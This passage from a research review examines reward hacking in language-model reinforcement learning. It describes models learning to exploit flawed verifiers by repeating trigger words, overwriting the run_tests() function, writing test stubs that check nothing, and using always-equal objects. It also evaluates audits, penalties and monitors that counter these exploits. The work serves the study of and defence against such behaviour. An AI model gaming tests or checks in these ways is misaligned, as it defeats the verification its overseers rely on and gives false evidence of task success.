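Trigger phrases associated with correct work led to plateaus. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt endlessly without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model dropped it while learning to do the sums. A harmful exploit apparently has to be common enough at the start to spread before honest attempts become reliable. Developers could estimate a trigger's frequency and conditional advantage before a run, but they would have to suspect the trigger first. Estimating conditional advantage also requires true labels for a sample of responses.

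The number of prompts on which the verifier accepts the same wrong behaviour also matters. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications with a verifier that accepted one designated wrong answer per problem, and varied how many problems shared that answer. When each problem had its own, wrong answers ended up as 2.5% of accepted responses, down from 12.8% before training. When all 64 problems shared one, the average was 16%, though it ranged from 2% to 56% across ten seeds. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so accepting an answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. "Python" is rewarded on every problem, so no problem makes it less likely. The paper, *Wrong the Same Way*, also compared verifier fixes that removed equally many errors and found differences of up to 38 points in true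 accuracy, which favours fixing the mistakes that a model repeats across prompts.

### What a patch would find

If the developers repaired each of these verifiers at step 500 and continued training, the model would still have to produce correct responses for training to reinforce. Egashira and colleagues report the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in five tries, which estimates how often a group of five responses would include a correct one. For Qwen, it is 84.0% after "Certainly", 81.1% after the looser near-miss rule and 2.2% after "python". For OLMo, it is 74.0%, 62.3% and 8.4%.

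A patch should therefore work quickly after either plateau. Wrong answers that used to pass would fail, correct ones would get a positive advantage in many groups, and accuracy would probably start rising again. The word "Certainly" might never go away, because if every rollout opens with it, correct or incorrect, the advantages don't penalize it. A developer who measured the exploit by counting the trigger would see no change, even though the word no longer earned any reward and did no harm.

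Near-miss training made OLMo more accurate on a single try, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 tries fell from 75.8% before any training to about 70%. Part of the gain in single-try accuracy may come from narrower sampling rather than better arithmetic, since even before training, Qwen answers 53.3% correctly when it samples at a temperature of 0.6.

After "python", nearly all of Qwen's groups would contain only wrong answers, so patching the verifier would leave them with no gradient. But a *q* of 0.6% or 2% is much less severe than 0.01%, where the escape times in the worked example run to thousands of units. At 0.6% or 2%, they would be in the tens. The remaining correct answers are also unevenly spread, with all of Qwen's falling on 20 of the 500 problems. Recovery would have to start on the few problems the model still sometimes solves and reach the rest through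 the shared weights.

No run in the paper or its appendices repairs the verifier midway. The closest experiment alternates between a flawed verifier and a perfect one throughout training. In the plateau cases, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy. With "python", using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, while using it on every second step prevented it. The models usually kept the trigger, and the false-positive rate on the flawed steps still rose to 1. They learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, after which the flawed steps rewarded every response and only the perfect steps had any effect. Training used the perfect verifier early and often, so these models never had to recover from a completed collapse.

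In one run, where wrong answers containing "python" were rewarded only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell as before but began to recover without intervention after about step 100, then settled at a middling level. Rad and colleagues' formula may explain the recovery. Once almost every response contains the word, wrong answers pass 80% of the time regardless of their content, so the verifier's error is in effect random noise. *J* is then 0.2 and *σ* about 0.4, which gives correct answers an advantage of 0.5 over wrong ones. If the word were always rewarded, *J* would be zero and correct answers would have no advantage. A real patch would create a much larger difference in reward, so the recovery is encouraging. However, it began after about 100 steps, and a model that had trained on the exploit for 500 might have had fewer correct answers left to build on.

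Another experiment resembles the situation after a patch, because the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so almost everything the models initially wrote earned no reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive words. Evidently, a model can abandon a dominant habit when a rare alternative earns reward. However, these models were freshly pretrained and had varied outputs, and they had to switch languages or find a trick rather than recover a lost skill.

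### Why rewards alone cannot separate exploits from correct responses

While the flawed verifier is in place, exploits and correct responses earn the same reward, yet one can still crowd out the other. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive an equation for this. Let *E* be the probability of an exploit, *C* the probability of a correct response, *p* = *E* + *C* the probability that the verifier accepts, and *h* = *E*/*p* the exploits' share of accepted responses. Under idealized training with exact gradients, the log-odds of exploits against correct responses change at the rate:

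d log(*E*/*C*)/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*) · [(**e** − **c**)·(**c** − **f**) + *h*‖**e** − **c**‖²]

The vectors **e**, **c** and **f** are the gradients of the log-probabilities of exploits, correct responses and failures. Each points in the direction of weight change that most increases the probability of that kind of response.

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the brackets correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over failures also favour exploits over correct responses. In the "python" runs, for example, learning to finish with a clearly stated number might help both. The term can also be negative, and then learning the task works against the exploit.

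They call the second term hack bias. Exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the more common they are, the more strongly training favours them. This term is never negative. In the simplest case, with one response of each kind and a separate logit for each, the whole expression reduces to (1 − *p*)(*E* − *C*), and whichever accepted response is more common pulls further ahead. The factor 1 − *p* slows the change as acceptance nears 100%. Most of the damage to *q* therefore happens while the reward is still rising, and a developer who patches the verifier after the reward has levelled off will probably be too late.

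The researchers tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last two of the answer's 12 digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could exploit the verifier by copying the hint. Supervised training first taught the model a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failures. Then 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 responses per round and no KL penalty, raised acceptance from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five seeds. With a different starting mixture, correctness fell to 0.5%.

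So few responses could have such a large effect because the supervised phase had already made copying common. The final values of *q* are close to those in the "python" runs, although the task, model and exploit all differ. Two small experiments do not establish a typical value, and both used shorter training runs than a large developer would.

This decline can't be detected from the training record. Moya and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical worlds that share the same verifier. In one, type A responses are correct and type B responses are exploits, and in the other the roles are reversed. The verifier accepts both types in both worlds, so the rewards, gradients and trained model are identical. Any rule that used only this record to suppress exploits in one world would suppress correct responses in the other. The proof covers KL penalties, and the same reasoning extends to entropy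 bonuses, because neither depends on which accepted responses are correct.

The proof limits only what can be guaranteed, so a KL penalty may still help on a particular task. A person who reads the responses can often see at once that copying a hint is cheating. Patching the verifier to reject what it used to accept brings in the same kind of outside knowledge. The proof assumes a fixed verifier, so it does not apply across that change.

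Moya and colleagues add outside knowledge by auditing accepted responses to check whether they are truly correct. They use the audited responses to estimate the direction that would increase exploits, then subtract it from each update. In their main version, they first remove the part of that direction that would also change the acceptance rate. To a first approximation, any probability that exploits lose then goes to correct responses.

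| After 20 rounds | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Simpler correction, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Simpler correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run and reduced accuracy only slightly. The simpler correction, which skips the adjustment for acceptance, did just as well in the end. The adjustment mainly saved time. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness was 85.0% with the adjustment and 65.6% without it.

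All of these corrected runs began from the supervised checkpoint, where 30.5% of responses were correct, so they show that audits can prevent convergence on an exploit. It would be harder to correct the model that GRPO had already trained to exploit the verifier, where only 2.2% of responses were correct. The correction compares each response's audit label with those of the other seven in its group, so when all eight are exploits, the labels are identical and the correction is zero. If the problems were equally hard, only about one group in six would contain a correct response. With two groups per round, the fully audited correction would be nonzero in about three rounds out of ten. It might still succeed, because Moya and colleagues scale every nonzero correction up to a minimum size, so a single correct response could produce a usefully large weight update.

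## Coding with rewritable tests: an exploit abandoned while it did not pay

In Wu and Tang's coding runs, two models began by rewriting their tests, largely stopped when the rewrites kept failing, and started again once a different rewrite worked. The failing rewrites received the same reward that rewrites would receive after a patch, and training moved the models away from them within a few steps.

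### The LeetCode environment

Wong, Engels and Nanda give the fullest account of such an environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems, leaving out any that the model already solved in all 16 tries. It solved about 20% at the start. The rewards were again 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test.

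The prompt mentions that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". If the response defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one and the verifier runs it instead. Nothing in the prompt suggests doing this.

The researchers also ran the true tests on every response, which let them sort responses into five kinds:

| Kind of response | Defines run_tests() | Passes its own version | Passes the true tests |
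|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failed exploit | Yes | No | Not considered |
| Correct, with overwrite | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct | No | – | Yes |
| Incorrect | No | – | No |

Only the first row counts towards the exploit rate. Evaluations of a trained model used other names for the test function, to check that the model had not simply memorized a definition of run_tests().

*SimHack* uses a stricter label for the same loophole. A correct program also counts as an exploit if its accompanying test function would accept a placeholder that always returns 0, would reject the reference solution, or checks less than the true tests. A model could therefore have an exploit rate near 100% and still solve many of the problems.

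The exploit took over in all ten runs, each of which lasted 400 steps with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. In an earlier version of the environment, Qwen3-4B tried to overwrite the tests in only 0.09% of responses before training, but exploits outnumbered correct responses within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its responses to new problems were exploits, and another 14% were correct programs that also overwrote the tests.

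This is unsurprising given the rewards. According to Wong and colleagues, the model solves about 35% of problems when the exploit breaks out, so an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 on average, while a working overwrite earns 3.5. But a model has to sample a working exploit before training can reinforce it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which covers many variations of reinforcement learning in another coding environment, models learned to exploit the verifier very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits.

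### Three phases

Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 200 steps with the same rewards and batch size. They chose models from late 2024 because most later model families had already gone through reinforcement learning of this kind, and that earlier training could have affected the results.

During roughly the first 10 steps, a large share of rollouts rewrote the test function, but the rewrites mostly failed. They contained assert statements, which raise an error when a condition is false, that the model's own program could not satisfy. In one example from step 5, Phi had to write a program that checks whether two strings are one edit apart. One of its assertions expected "False" for "abc" and "abdc", although inserting a "d" turns one into the other. Its program would return "True" and fail that test. The response earned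 0.5.

Between about steps 10 and 25, the models rewrote tests less often and mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting tests, this time in a way that worked. At step 100, for example, Phi wrote a test function that prints "All tests pass" and checks nothing, and the response received a reward of 3.5. Rewrites like this dominated the rest of training. Both models went through the same three phases in all five random seeds.

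### Why the failing rewrites faded

A failed attempt to rewrite the tests gets a reward of 0.5 if it compiles, the same as an honest program that fails. Training therefore moved the models away from rewriting the tests only when a group contained a response with a higher reward, such as a correct program.

Rewriting the tests could also lower the reward for a correct program, which earns 3.5 on its own but 0.5 if a rewritten test function contains one mistaken assertion. This probably made rewriting less likely to earn the full reward than an honest attempt, although Wu and Tang did not test this explanation.

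If developers made the tests read-only, a model would get much the same rewards as in the middle phase. The models still sampled honest attempts in that phase, and some succeeded. Training reinforced these successes and shifted the policy towards honest attempts in 10 to 15 steps.

This case is only analogous to a patch, because the early rewrites had never earned reward. Training had therefore not reinforced them, and the policy had not converged on them. After a real patch, the policy would start out much more likely to use the exploit and less likely to write correct programs. Wu and Tang report no measurements of policy entropy. Their evidence that the models still varied their behaviour is the share of each kind of rollout at each step.

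The early rewrites may not have been attempts to cheat, either. Coding models often add tests to their answers, and the assertions in the example look like genuine tests with a wrong expected value. If so, the models gave up a habit of writing tests, which may be easier to lose than an established exploit.

A model can also keep overwriting tests when exploits are excluded from training. In one set of runs, Wong and colleagues used the true tests to identify every exploit and dropped it from the weight updates. Exploiting still emerged in four of ten runs. The filter kept correct programs that overwrote the tests, so training continued to reinforce the overwrite along with the solution. The early rewrites in Wu and Tang's experiment mostly occurred in failed attempts, so training rarely reinforced them this way.

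### Why rewriting returned

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to rewriting tests because correct programs were too rare. To test this, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi then continued to solve problems and never returned to rewriting, while Llama solved fewer problems and still returned to it.

They then limited how many of the 256 rollouts could contribute to each update as correct solutions, with limits from 50 down to 10. In both models, successful rewriting took over sooner when the limit was lower. The problems and the loophole stayed the same, so this is good evidence that scarce reward for solving the problems drives the models back to the exploit.

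The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. If a group of 16 contains one working rewrite and 15 failures that all compile, the rewrite gets an advantage of 3.75, the same as a lone correct program would. If eight of the others are correct programs, its advantage falls to about 0.85. A rewrite that only prints a message also works on every problem, so every successful rewrite reinforces nearly the same few lines of code, whereas each problem needs its own correct program.

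Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts also taught the models what kind of output passes, which helped them find a better rewrite. Their experiments don't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that the models occasionally sampled a rewrite without assertions and training amplified it.

Wong and colleagues' results also point to scarcity. With an easier training set, on which the model initially solved 49% of problems, six of ten runs learned to exploit the tests, compared with all ten on the standard set. The exploit also appeared about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps barely changed their exploit rates, so easier problems appear to have prevented the exploit from taking over in some runs and delayed it in others.

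In *SimHack*, ordering the problems from easiest to hardest also brought the exploit on earlier than many other orders did. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct programs compete with an exploit the model has already found. They found that sampling more rollouts per problem can have the same effect, because it makes the model more likely to discover the exploit.

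That result complicates using larger groups after a patch, because they are also more likely to contain a new exploit, such as special-casing the tests or rewriting them in a way that a detector misses. Methods that raise a collapsed policy's entropy carry the same risk, especially on problems the model can rarely solve.

A penalty can also push a model towards responses that neither cheat nor solve anything. Wong and colleagues saw training collapse in 12 of their 670 runs, all in the coding environment. Rewards fell to nearly the same low value for every response, the advantages became zero and entropy collapsed. Each of the 12 runs used either a monitor to detect cheating or partial credit for passing some of the tests, so none was an ordinary exploit run.

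In the monitored runs, penalties pushed most of a group's rewards below zero. A few useless responses, such as a function that returned its input unchanged, were not penalized and so scored higher than the rest. Training reinforced these responses until they dominated.

### What a patch would find after 200 steps

Wu and Tang measured how often their trained models solved new LeetCode problems when the models could not rewrite the tests. This approximates *q*, the probability of a correct response, when the environment is patched. Phi succeeded 1.2% of the time and Llama 1.9%, close to the 0.6% and 2% that remained after the "python" runs in the arithmetic experiments. Training with protected tests had produced success rates of 15.2% for Phi and 6.8% for Llama.

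If every problem were equally hard, a *q* of 1.2% would put at least one correct program in about 18% of groups of 16. With 16 groups per step, the model could learn something about solving the task from about three of them. The true number is probably lower, because a model's successes tend to be concentrated on a few easier problems. Even so, the worked example's formula gives an escape time of only about 11 units.

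Phi also kept most of its coding ability on other benchmarks. It solved 57.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, compared with 68.2% after training with protected tests. Its poor LeetCode results apparently came more from no longer making serious attempts than from forgetting how to program. Raising the share of serious attempts might therefore restore much of its performance, but nobody resumed training to test this.

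Newer models retained more of their ability to solve problems. After the same training with writable tests, Qwen3-4B had an exploit rate of 79.0% but still solved 11.5% of problems without write access. If all problems were equally difficult, as assumed above, about 86% of its groups would contain a correct program, so it would probably recover quickly after a patch. Developers could have inferred little about this remaining ability from the exploit rate.

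### Changing the advantage before the exploit takes over

Wu and Tang's remedy, Advantage Modification, lowers the reward of rollouts in which the model's activations resemble those for shortcuts. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations other than coding, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem versus fixing it properly. They averaged the difference between the model's activations for the two sentences over 60 of the pairs to get a direction **d**, which correctly ranked all 20 pairs held out as a check.

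Each rollout's score is *sᵢ* = **h**ᵢ · **d**, where **h**ᵢ is a vector of the model's activations for that rollout. The method compares this with the group's mean score *s̄* and standard deviation *σₛ*:

*zᵢ* = (*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / max(*σₛ*, 0.1)

If *zᵢ* is positive, the more effective of two versions changes the reward to:

*rᵢ′* = *rᵢ* · (1 − *α* · sigmoid(*zᵢ*))

Other rewards stay the same. The sigmoid function rises from 0.5 at *z* = 0 towards 1, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO then calculates the advantages from the changed rewards. (The paper's description takes **h** from the last token of the prompt, where every rollout in a group would have the same score. The researchers presumably used activations from the response.)

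The strength matters because a discounted exploit can still have a higher reward than failure. For a working rewrite with a reward of 3.5 and a *z* of 1, the reward falls to 0.94 at *α* = 1, still above the 0.5 for an ordinary failure, and to −1.62 at *α* = 2. This probably explains why Phi's exploit rate dropped from 84.0% to 24.9% between those settings. The other version, which subtracts *α* · *z* from the reward, worked less well. It leaves the same rewrite with a reward of 1.5 at *α* = 2.

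The table gives the results after training, in per cent. Wu and Tang measured exploit rates with writable tests and the share of problems solved without them.

| Training | Phi, exploit rate | Phi, solved | Llama, exploit rate | Llama, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected tests | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Writable tests, no remedy | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
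| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Advantage Modification, subtracting | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Advantage Modification, multiplying | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

The multiplying version also reduced Qwen3-4B's exploit rate from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised the share of problems it solved from 11.5% to 20.1%. Wu and Tang chose *α* = 2 from tests on Phi, so the gains on the other models are more convincing. The judge, which received only a general instruction to look for cheating, came fairly close to the multiplying version and beat the subtracting version by a wide margin. A developer without access to the model's activations could therefore get much of the benefit by using a judge.

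All of these remedies were in place from the start of training, when the models still made many honest attempts. Li and colleagues' audits, in the same environment, begin only after cheating has spread. Advantage Modification would probably do less for a model that has fully converged. Because it compares rollouts within a group, it would still produce advantages when all 16 are exploits, penalizing those with above-average shortcut scores. But the group would contain no correct program to reinforce, so the model would only learn to prefer exploits that look less like shortcuts.

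## Correcting the reward after an exploit has spread

Developers who discover an exploit late have to correct the reward of a model that already relies on it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this after full convergence. They let a flawed reward collapse a model's entropy, then replaced that reward with real test results and continued training.

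### Replacing the reward after entropy has collapsed

Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems using a flawed reward based on the model's own confidence. They rewarded it for concentrating its next-token probabilities, without checking whether its programs worked. Short responses received higher rewards, and the average length fell from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or less by step 100. In one version, a measure of entropy fell from 1.06 to 0.14 by step 105. The researchers then trained saved checkpoints with GRPO on real test cases for 40 steps each.

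The table shows the percentage of correct answers on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, for three ways of measuring confidence. GRPO with real tests from the beginning reached 15.4%.

| Confidence measure rewarded first | Real tests from step 50 | Real tests from step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (distance from a uniform distribution) | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| Probability disparity (gap between the two likeliest tokens) | 14.6 | 14.2 |
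| Token entropy (lower entropy earns more) | 15.1 | 14.8 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the collapse removes the variance that training needs and is difficult to reverse. The self-certainty runs fit this conclusion, but the other two versions had collapsed to a similar entropy, about 0.13, and nearly caught up within 40 steps, with accuracy still rising. Entropy when the reward is corrected evidently doesn't determine how well a model recovers.

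The models had also kept some of their ability. An uninterrupted self-certainty run still answered correctly 9.3% of the time at step 200, so many of the 16-rollout groups after step 105 probably contained a correct program. The arithmetic model that learned to write "python" answered correctly only 0.6% of the time, so GRPO would have had much less to reinforce.

### Switching to the true tests at a 40% exploit rate

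In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) corrected a verifier that a model was exploiting. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competitive programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests it passed. A program could exploit the verifier in three ways: by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting before a test could fail, or adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run.

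At about step 180, 40% of rollouts were exploits and the rate was still rising. The researchers copied this checkpoint and continued training one copy with the complete test suite as its reward. The exploit rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. Meanwhile, the share of responses that passed both the original tests and the complete suite recovered towards 49%.

The worked example predicts fast recovery for a run like this. Six in ten rollouts did not use the exploit, so nearly every group would have contained different rewards to compare. Partial credit also helped, because a program that passed half of the true tests earned more than one that passed none.

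### What a caught exploit should earn

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test of correcting the reward partway through training, using a stronger verifier to audit some of the passing responses.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B, training a small set of added weights | Qwen2.5-3B, training all weights |
| Starting checkpoint | Step 80, 24.2% exploits | Step 32, 25.4% exploits |
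| Rollouts per step | 16 problems × 16 | 32 problems × 8 |
| Reward for passing / failing | 3.5 / 0.5 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Main audit budget | 33% of passing responses | 28% of passing responses |

Each continuation lasted 40 steps. The main comparisons used three random seeds, and many of the others used one or two. In LeetCode, the exploit was again to define a new run_tests() function. In *Countdown-Code*, the model usually changed the target number to the value of its arithmetic expression.

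If a LeetCode group of 16 rollouts has four exploits and 12 ordinary failures, the mean reward is (4 × 3.5 + 12 × 0.5)/16 = 1.25, and the standard deviation is 1.34. Before any audit, each exploit has an advantage of (3.5 − 1.25)/1.34 = +1.68, and each failure has an advantage of −0.56.

Suppose an audit catches all four exploits and gives them the failure reward. All 16 rollouts now earn 0.5, so every advantage is zero. Training on this group then neither reinforces nor discourages the exploit.

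The reflected penalty sets a caught exploit's reward as far below the failure reward as the pass reward lies above it. With *a* for the pass reward and *b* for the failure reward, that is:

2*b* − *a* = 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5

The mean falls to −0.25 and the standard deviation stays at 1.34. Each exploit now has an advantage of −1.68 and each failure has +0.56, the same sizes as before with the signs reversed.

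The table adds two other groups, one that also contains correct programs and one that contains only exploits. It assumes that the audit catches every exploit.

| Group of 16 | Response | No audit | Failure reward | Reflected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 exploits, 12 failures | Exploit | +1.68 | 0 | −1.68 |
| | Failure | −0.56 | 0 | +0.56 |
| 4 correct, 4 exploits, 8 failures | Correct | +0.97 | +1.68 | +1.37 |
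| | Exploit | +0.97 | −0.56 | −1.37 |
| | Failure | −0.97 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 16 exploits | Exploit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty still doesn't help when all 16 rollouts are exploits. In the group of exploits and failures, lowering the exploits' reward below 0.5 changes their advantage to −1.68. Any reward above 0.5 leaves it at +1.68, so a detector that halved their reward to 1.75 would change nothing in this group.

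Li and colleagues first audited every passing LeetCode response. Without audits, 53.4% of rollouts in the last ten steps were exploits. When caught exploits received the failure reward, that share was 21.09%, 1.37% and 8.36% in three seeds. With the reflected penalty, it was zero in all three.

The failure reward may have given such uneven results because it does not directly discourage the model from replacing the tests. If the strong verifier catches every exploit and scores it as a failure, a response whose program has probability *s* of being correct earns 3.5 with probability *s* and 0.5 otherwise, whether or not it also replaces the tests. The frequency of replacement can therefore drift. In the last ten steps, 43.0%, 1.8% and 15.1% of responses in the three seeds still defined their own tests. Under the reflected penalty, replacing the tests lowers the reward by 3 points whenever the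 program is wrong, and at most 0.12% of responses replaced them.

When tests are read-only, trying to edit them neither raises nor lowers the reward, so developers may keep seeing attempts long after the exploit has been properly patched, even in a model that is learning the task well.

Li and colleagues also tried correcting the update instead of the reward, using an adapted version of Moya and colleagues' method, which subtracts an estimated exploit direction. In Countdown-Code, the exploit rate rose to 64.8%, but it ended at 15.2% without the step that protects the acceptance rate. The late start probably did not cause the rise, since Moya and colleagues succeeded from a checkpoint with more exploits (39.1%). The adaptation changed how the method measures directions, and the original guarantees no longer applied.

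### Which responses to audit

When Li and colleagues could audit only a third of the passing LeetCode responses, success depended on which ones they chose. The table gives exploit rates in the last ten steps. All the audited runs used the reflected penalty.

| Responses audited | Exploit rate, by seed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4 (one seed) |
| Single responses at random | 45.6, 49.9, 55.8 |
| Whole groups at random | 36.3, 51.7, 45.0 |
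| Whole groups, fewest passing responses first | 0.08, 0.00, 0.16 |

Random audits failed because most exploits escaped them. In a group of exploits and failures, an audit of the whole group changes each exploit's advantage from *A* to −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is:

(1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*

With *p* = 0.33, exploits keep about a third of their original advantage, so training still reinforces them. Random audits would have to cover more than half of such groups for training to discourage exploits.

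Another drawback of auditing single responses is that it can raise the advantage of the exploits it misses. If an audit catches one of the four exploits in the worked group, that exploit's advantage falls to −2.25, but the advantages of the other three rise from 1.68 to 1.75 because the penalty lowers the group's mean.

Starting with the groups that have the fewest passing responses puts the audits where exploits gain most. In a group of *K* rollouts with *k* passing, each uncaught exploit has an advantage of:

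*A* = √((*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*)/(*Kk*))

In a group of 16, a passing response has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if 12 pass. One audit can reverse the advantage of a lone passing response, while a group with 12 passing responses needs 12 audits to reverse all of their smaller advantages. Audits of groups with few passes also found exploits more often, probably because honest solutions are rarer on hard problems. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of these audits found an exploit, compared with 44% to 46% of audits of random groups.

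The method used about half as many audits as random selection over the whole run, because the audit budget was a share of passing responses and fewer responses passed as exploits disappeared. It also worked in Countdown-Code, where the exploit rate fell to 0.08% in one seed, compared with 50.1% when the researchers audited random groups.

Auditing the groups with the fewest passing responses did not help without the reflected penalty. Li and colleagues audited eight such groups at each step. When they gave caught exploits the failure reward, 46.4% of late rollouts were exploits, compared with 0.04% when they used the reflected penalty. Under the failure reward, exploits kept spreading in the unaudited groups. The share of exploits in groups with at least 12 passing responses rose from about half to over 80%, and the eight audited groups then contained no more exploits than eight random groups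 would have.

A fully converged run would resemble the end of that failed experiment. Nearly every group would consist of passing exploits, so sorting groups by how many responses pass would barely separate them. Each audited group would need about 16 audits and would usually provide no gradient.

Developers can partly predict whether a correction will work before they resume training. Li and colleagues sampled about 1,000 prompts from the starting checkpoint and added up the advantages that each audit method would leave on exploits. If the total was negative, they predicted an exploit rate below 2%, and otherwise a rate of at least 10%. The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 where they had recorded it beforehand. A more negative total did not reliably mean a better result. In a converged model, the total would be close to zero under any penalty, so the forecast would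 be less useful.

### A relapse and a later start

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes still reduced the LeetCode exploit rate to 0.12% and 0.27% in two seeds when the audit budget was 20% of passing responses. With a 10% budget, the rate ended at 40.2% and 45.0%.

Li and colleagues then tried to compensate for the 10% budget with a much heavier penalty, a reward of −11.5. The exploit rate fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20 but climbed back to 10.2% by steps 36 to 40. When they continued the run with a fresh optimizer, the exploit rate reached 44.9% within ten steps.

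A heavier penalty adds little because advantages depend on relative rewards. In the group with four correct programs, four exploits and eight failures, changing the exploit's reward from −2.5 to −11.5 moves its advantage only from −1.37 to −1.64. The correct programs' advantage falls from 1.37 to 0.88, and the failures' rises from zero to 0.38, so the extra penalty mainly reinforces failures. Exploits in unaudited groups still earn full reward.

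In one run with the same 10% budget, Li and colleagues kept the reflected penalty and multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after the division by the standard deviation. Exploits fell to 0.04% of rollouts. The larger correction affected the weight updates because it was applied after the normalization and so was not cancelled by it.

The relapse became visible only near the end of the 40 steps. Li and colleagues did not follow their successful runs for longer, so some of these may also have relapsed later.

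A pilot experiment suggests that starting later makes correction harder. It started from step 120 with a 20% audit budget, and auditing the groups with the fewest passes left a late exploit rate of 31.25%. The same method and budget had nearly eliminated exploits when started from step 80. The step-120 model was probably much closer to convergence on the exploit, since an unaudited continuation from step 80 had reached 53.4% exploits by about step 120. The pilot was mainly meant to test a different way of choosing audits, so this is a single comparison, and a larger budget might have succeeded.

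Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tested timing directly with Qwen3-VL-8B. The model learned to answer questions about the order of events in a video without relying on that order. Xu measured this by shuffling the frames and recording the share of answers that stayed the same. That share rose from 75–78% to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps, beginning around step 16.

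Xu then trained for 50 steps from each of three checkpoints, penalizing correct answers that did not change when the frames were shuffled. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when this training started before the rise, ended at about 74–78% when it started during the rise, and remained between 78% and 88% when it started afterwards.

There was only one run for each starting point, and the late correction may have needed more time. In another run, with the same penalty applied from the beginning, the share climbed to about 89% and then fell to 67% within 150 steps, so a strongly established shortcut could still reverse. Like the LeetCode pilot, these runs suggest that delay makes correction slower, but neither study shows a point after which correction becomes impossible.

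### Pushing off the exploit and pulling towards the task

Correcting the reward can push the policy away from the exploit by giving exploits a negative advantage, or pull it towards correct responses by giving those a positive advantage. The push only requires a response in the same group that scores higher than the exploit, such as an ordinary failure, while the pull requires a correct response.

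In the LeetCode runs, the push accounted for most of the effect of auditing. In the first seed, auditing the groups with the fewest passes reduced late exploits from 53.4% to 0.08% of rollouts, compared with no audits. Correct programs rose only from 37.0% to 41.8%, while failures rose from about 10% to 58%. The rise in failures equaled roughly nine tenths of the fall in exploits.

Many of the exploits were probably genuine but incorrect attempts with a replacement test function attached, so removing that function turns them into honest failures. The models still solved problems while replacing the tests. In the unaudited run, 98.3% of late responses defined their own tests, yet 37.0% of all responses contained a correct program. On the easiest third of a set of new problems, models trained with audits of random groups defined their own tests 98.6% of the time and still solved 97.5%.

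These models were therefore much easier to correct than Wu and Tang's, which solved fewer than 2% of new problems. An exploit can become nearly universal and still leave *q* high if it accompanies honest work, but it lowers *q* if it replaces that work.

Suppose a model has reached 97% exploits, 2% failures and 1% correct programs, with the same mixture on every problem. In groups of 16, the two ways of scoring a caught exploit would give:

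| Contents of the group | Share of groups | Failure reward | Reflected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only exploits | 61% | No gradient | No gradient |
| Exploits and failures | 24% | No gradient | Pushes towards failures |
| At least one correct program | 15% | Pulls towards correct programs | Pulls towards correct programs and penalizes exploits |

The reflected penalty makes more groups useful, but most of the additional ones reinforce failures. A lone failure among 15 exploits would get the same advantage as a lone correct program. Reinforcing failures can help if they are real attempts at the task, because the model then attempts it more often and some of those attempts may succeed.

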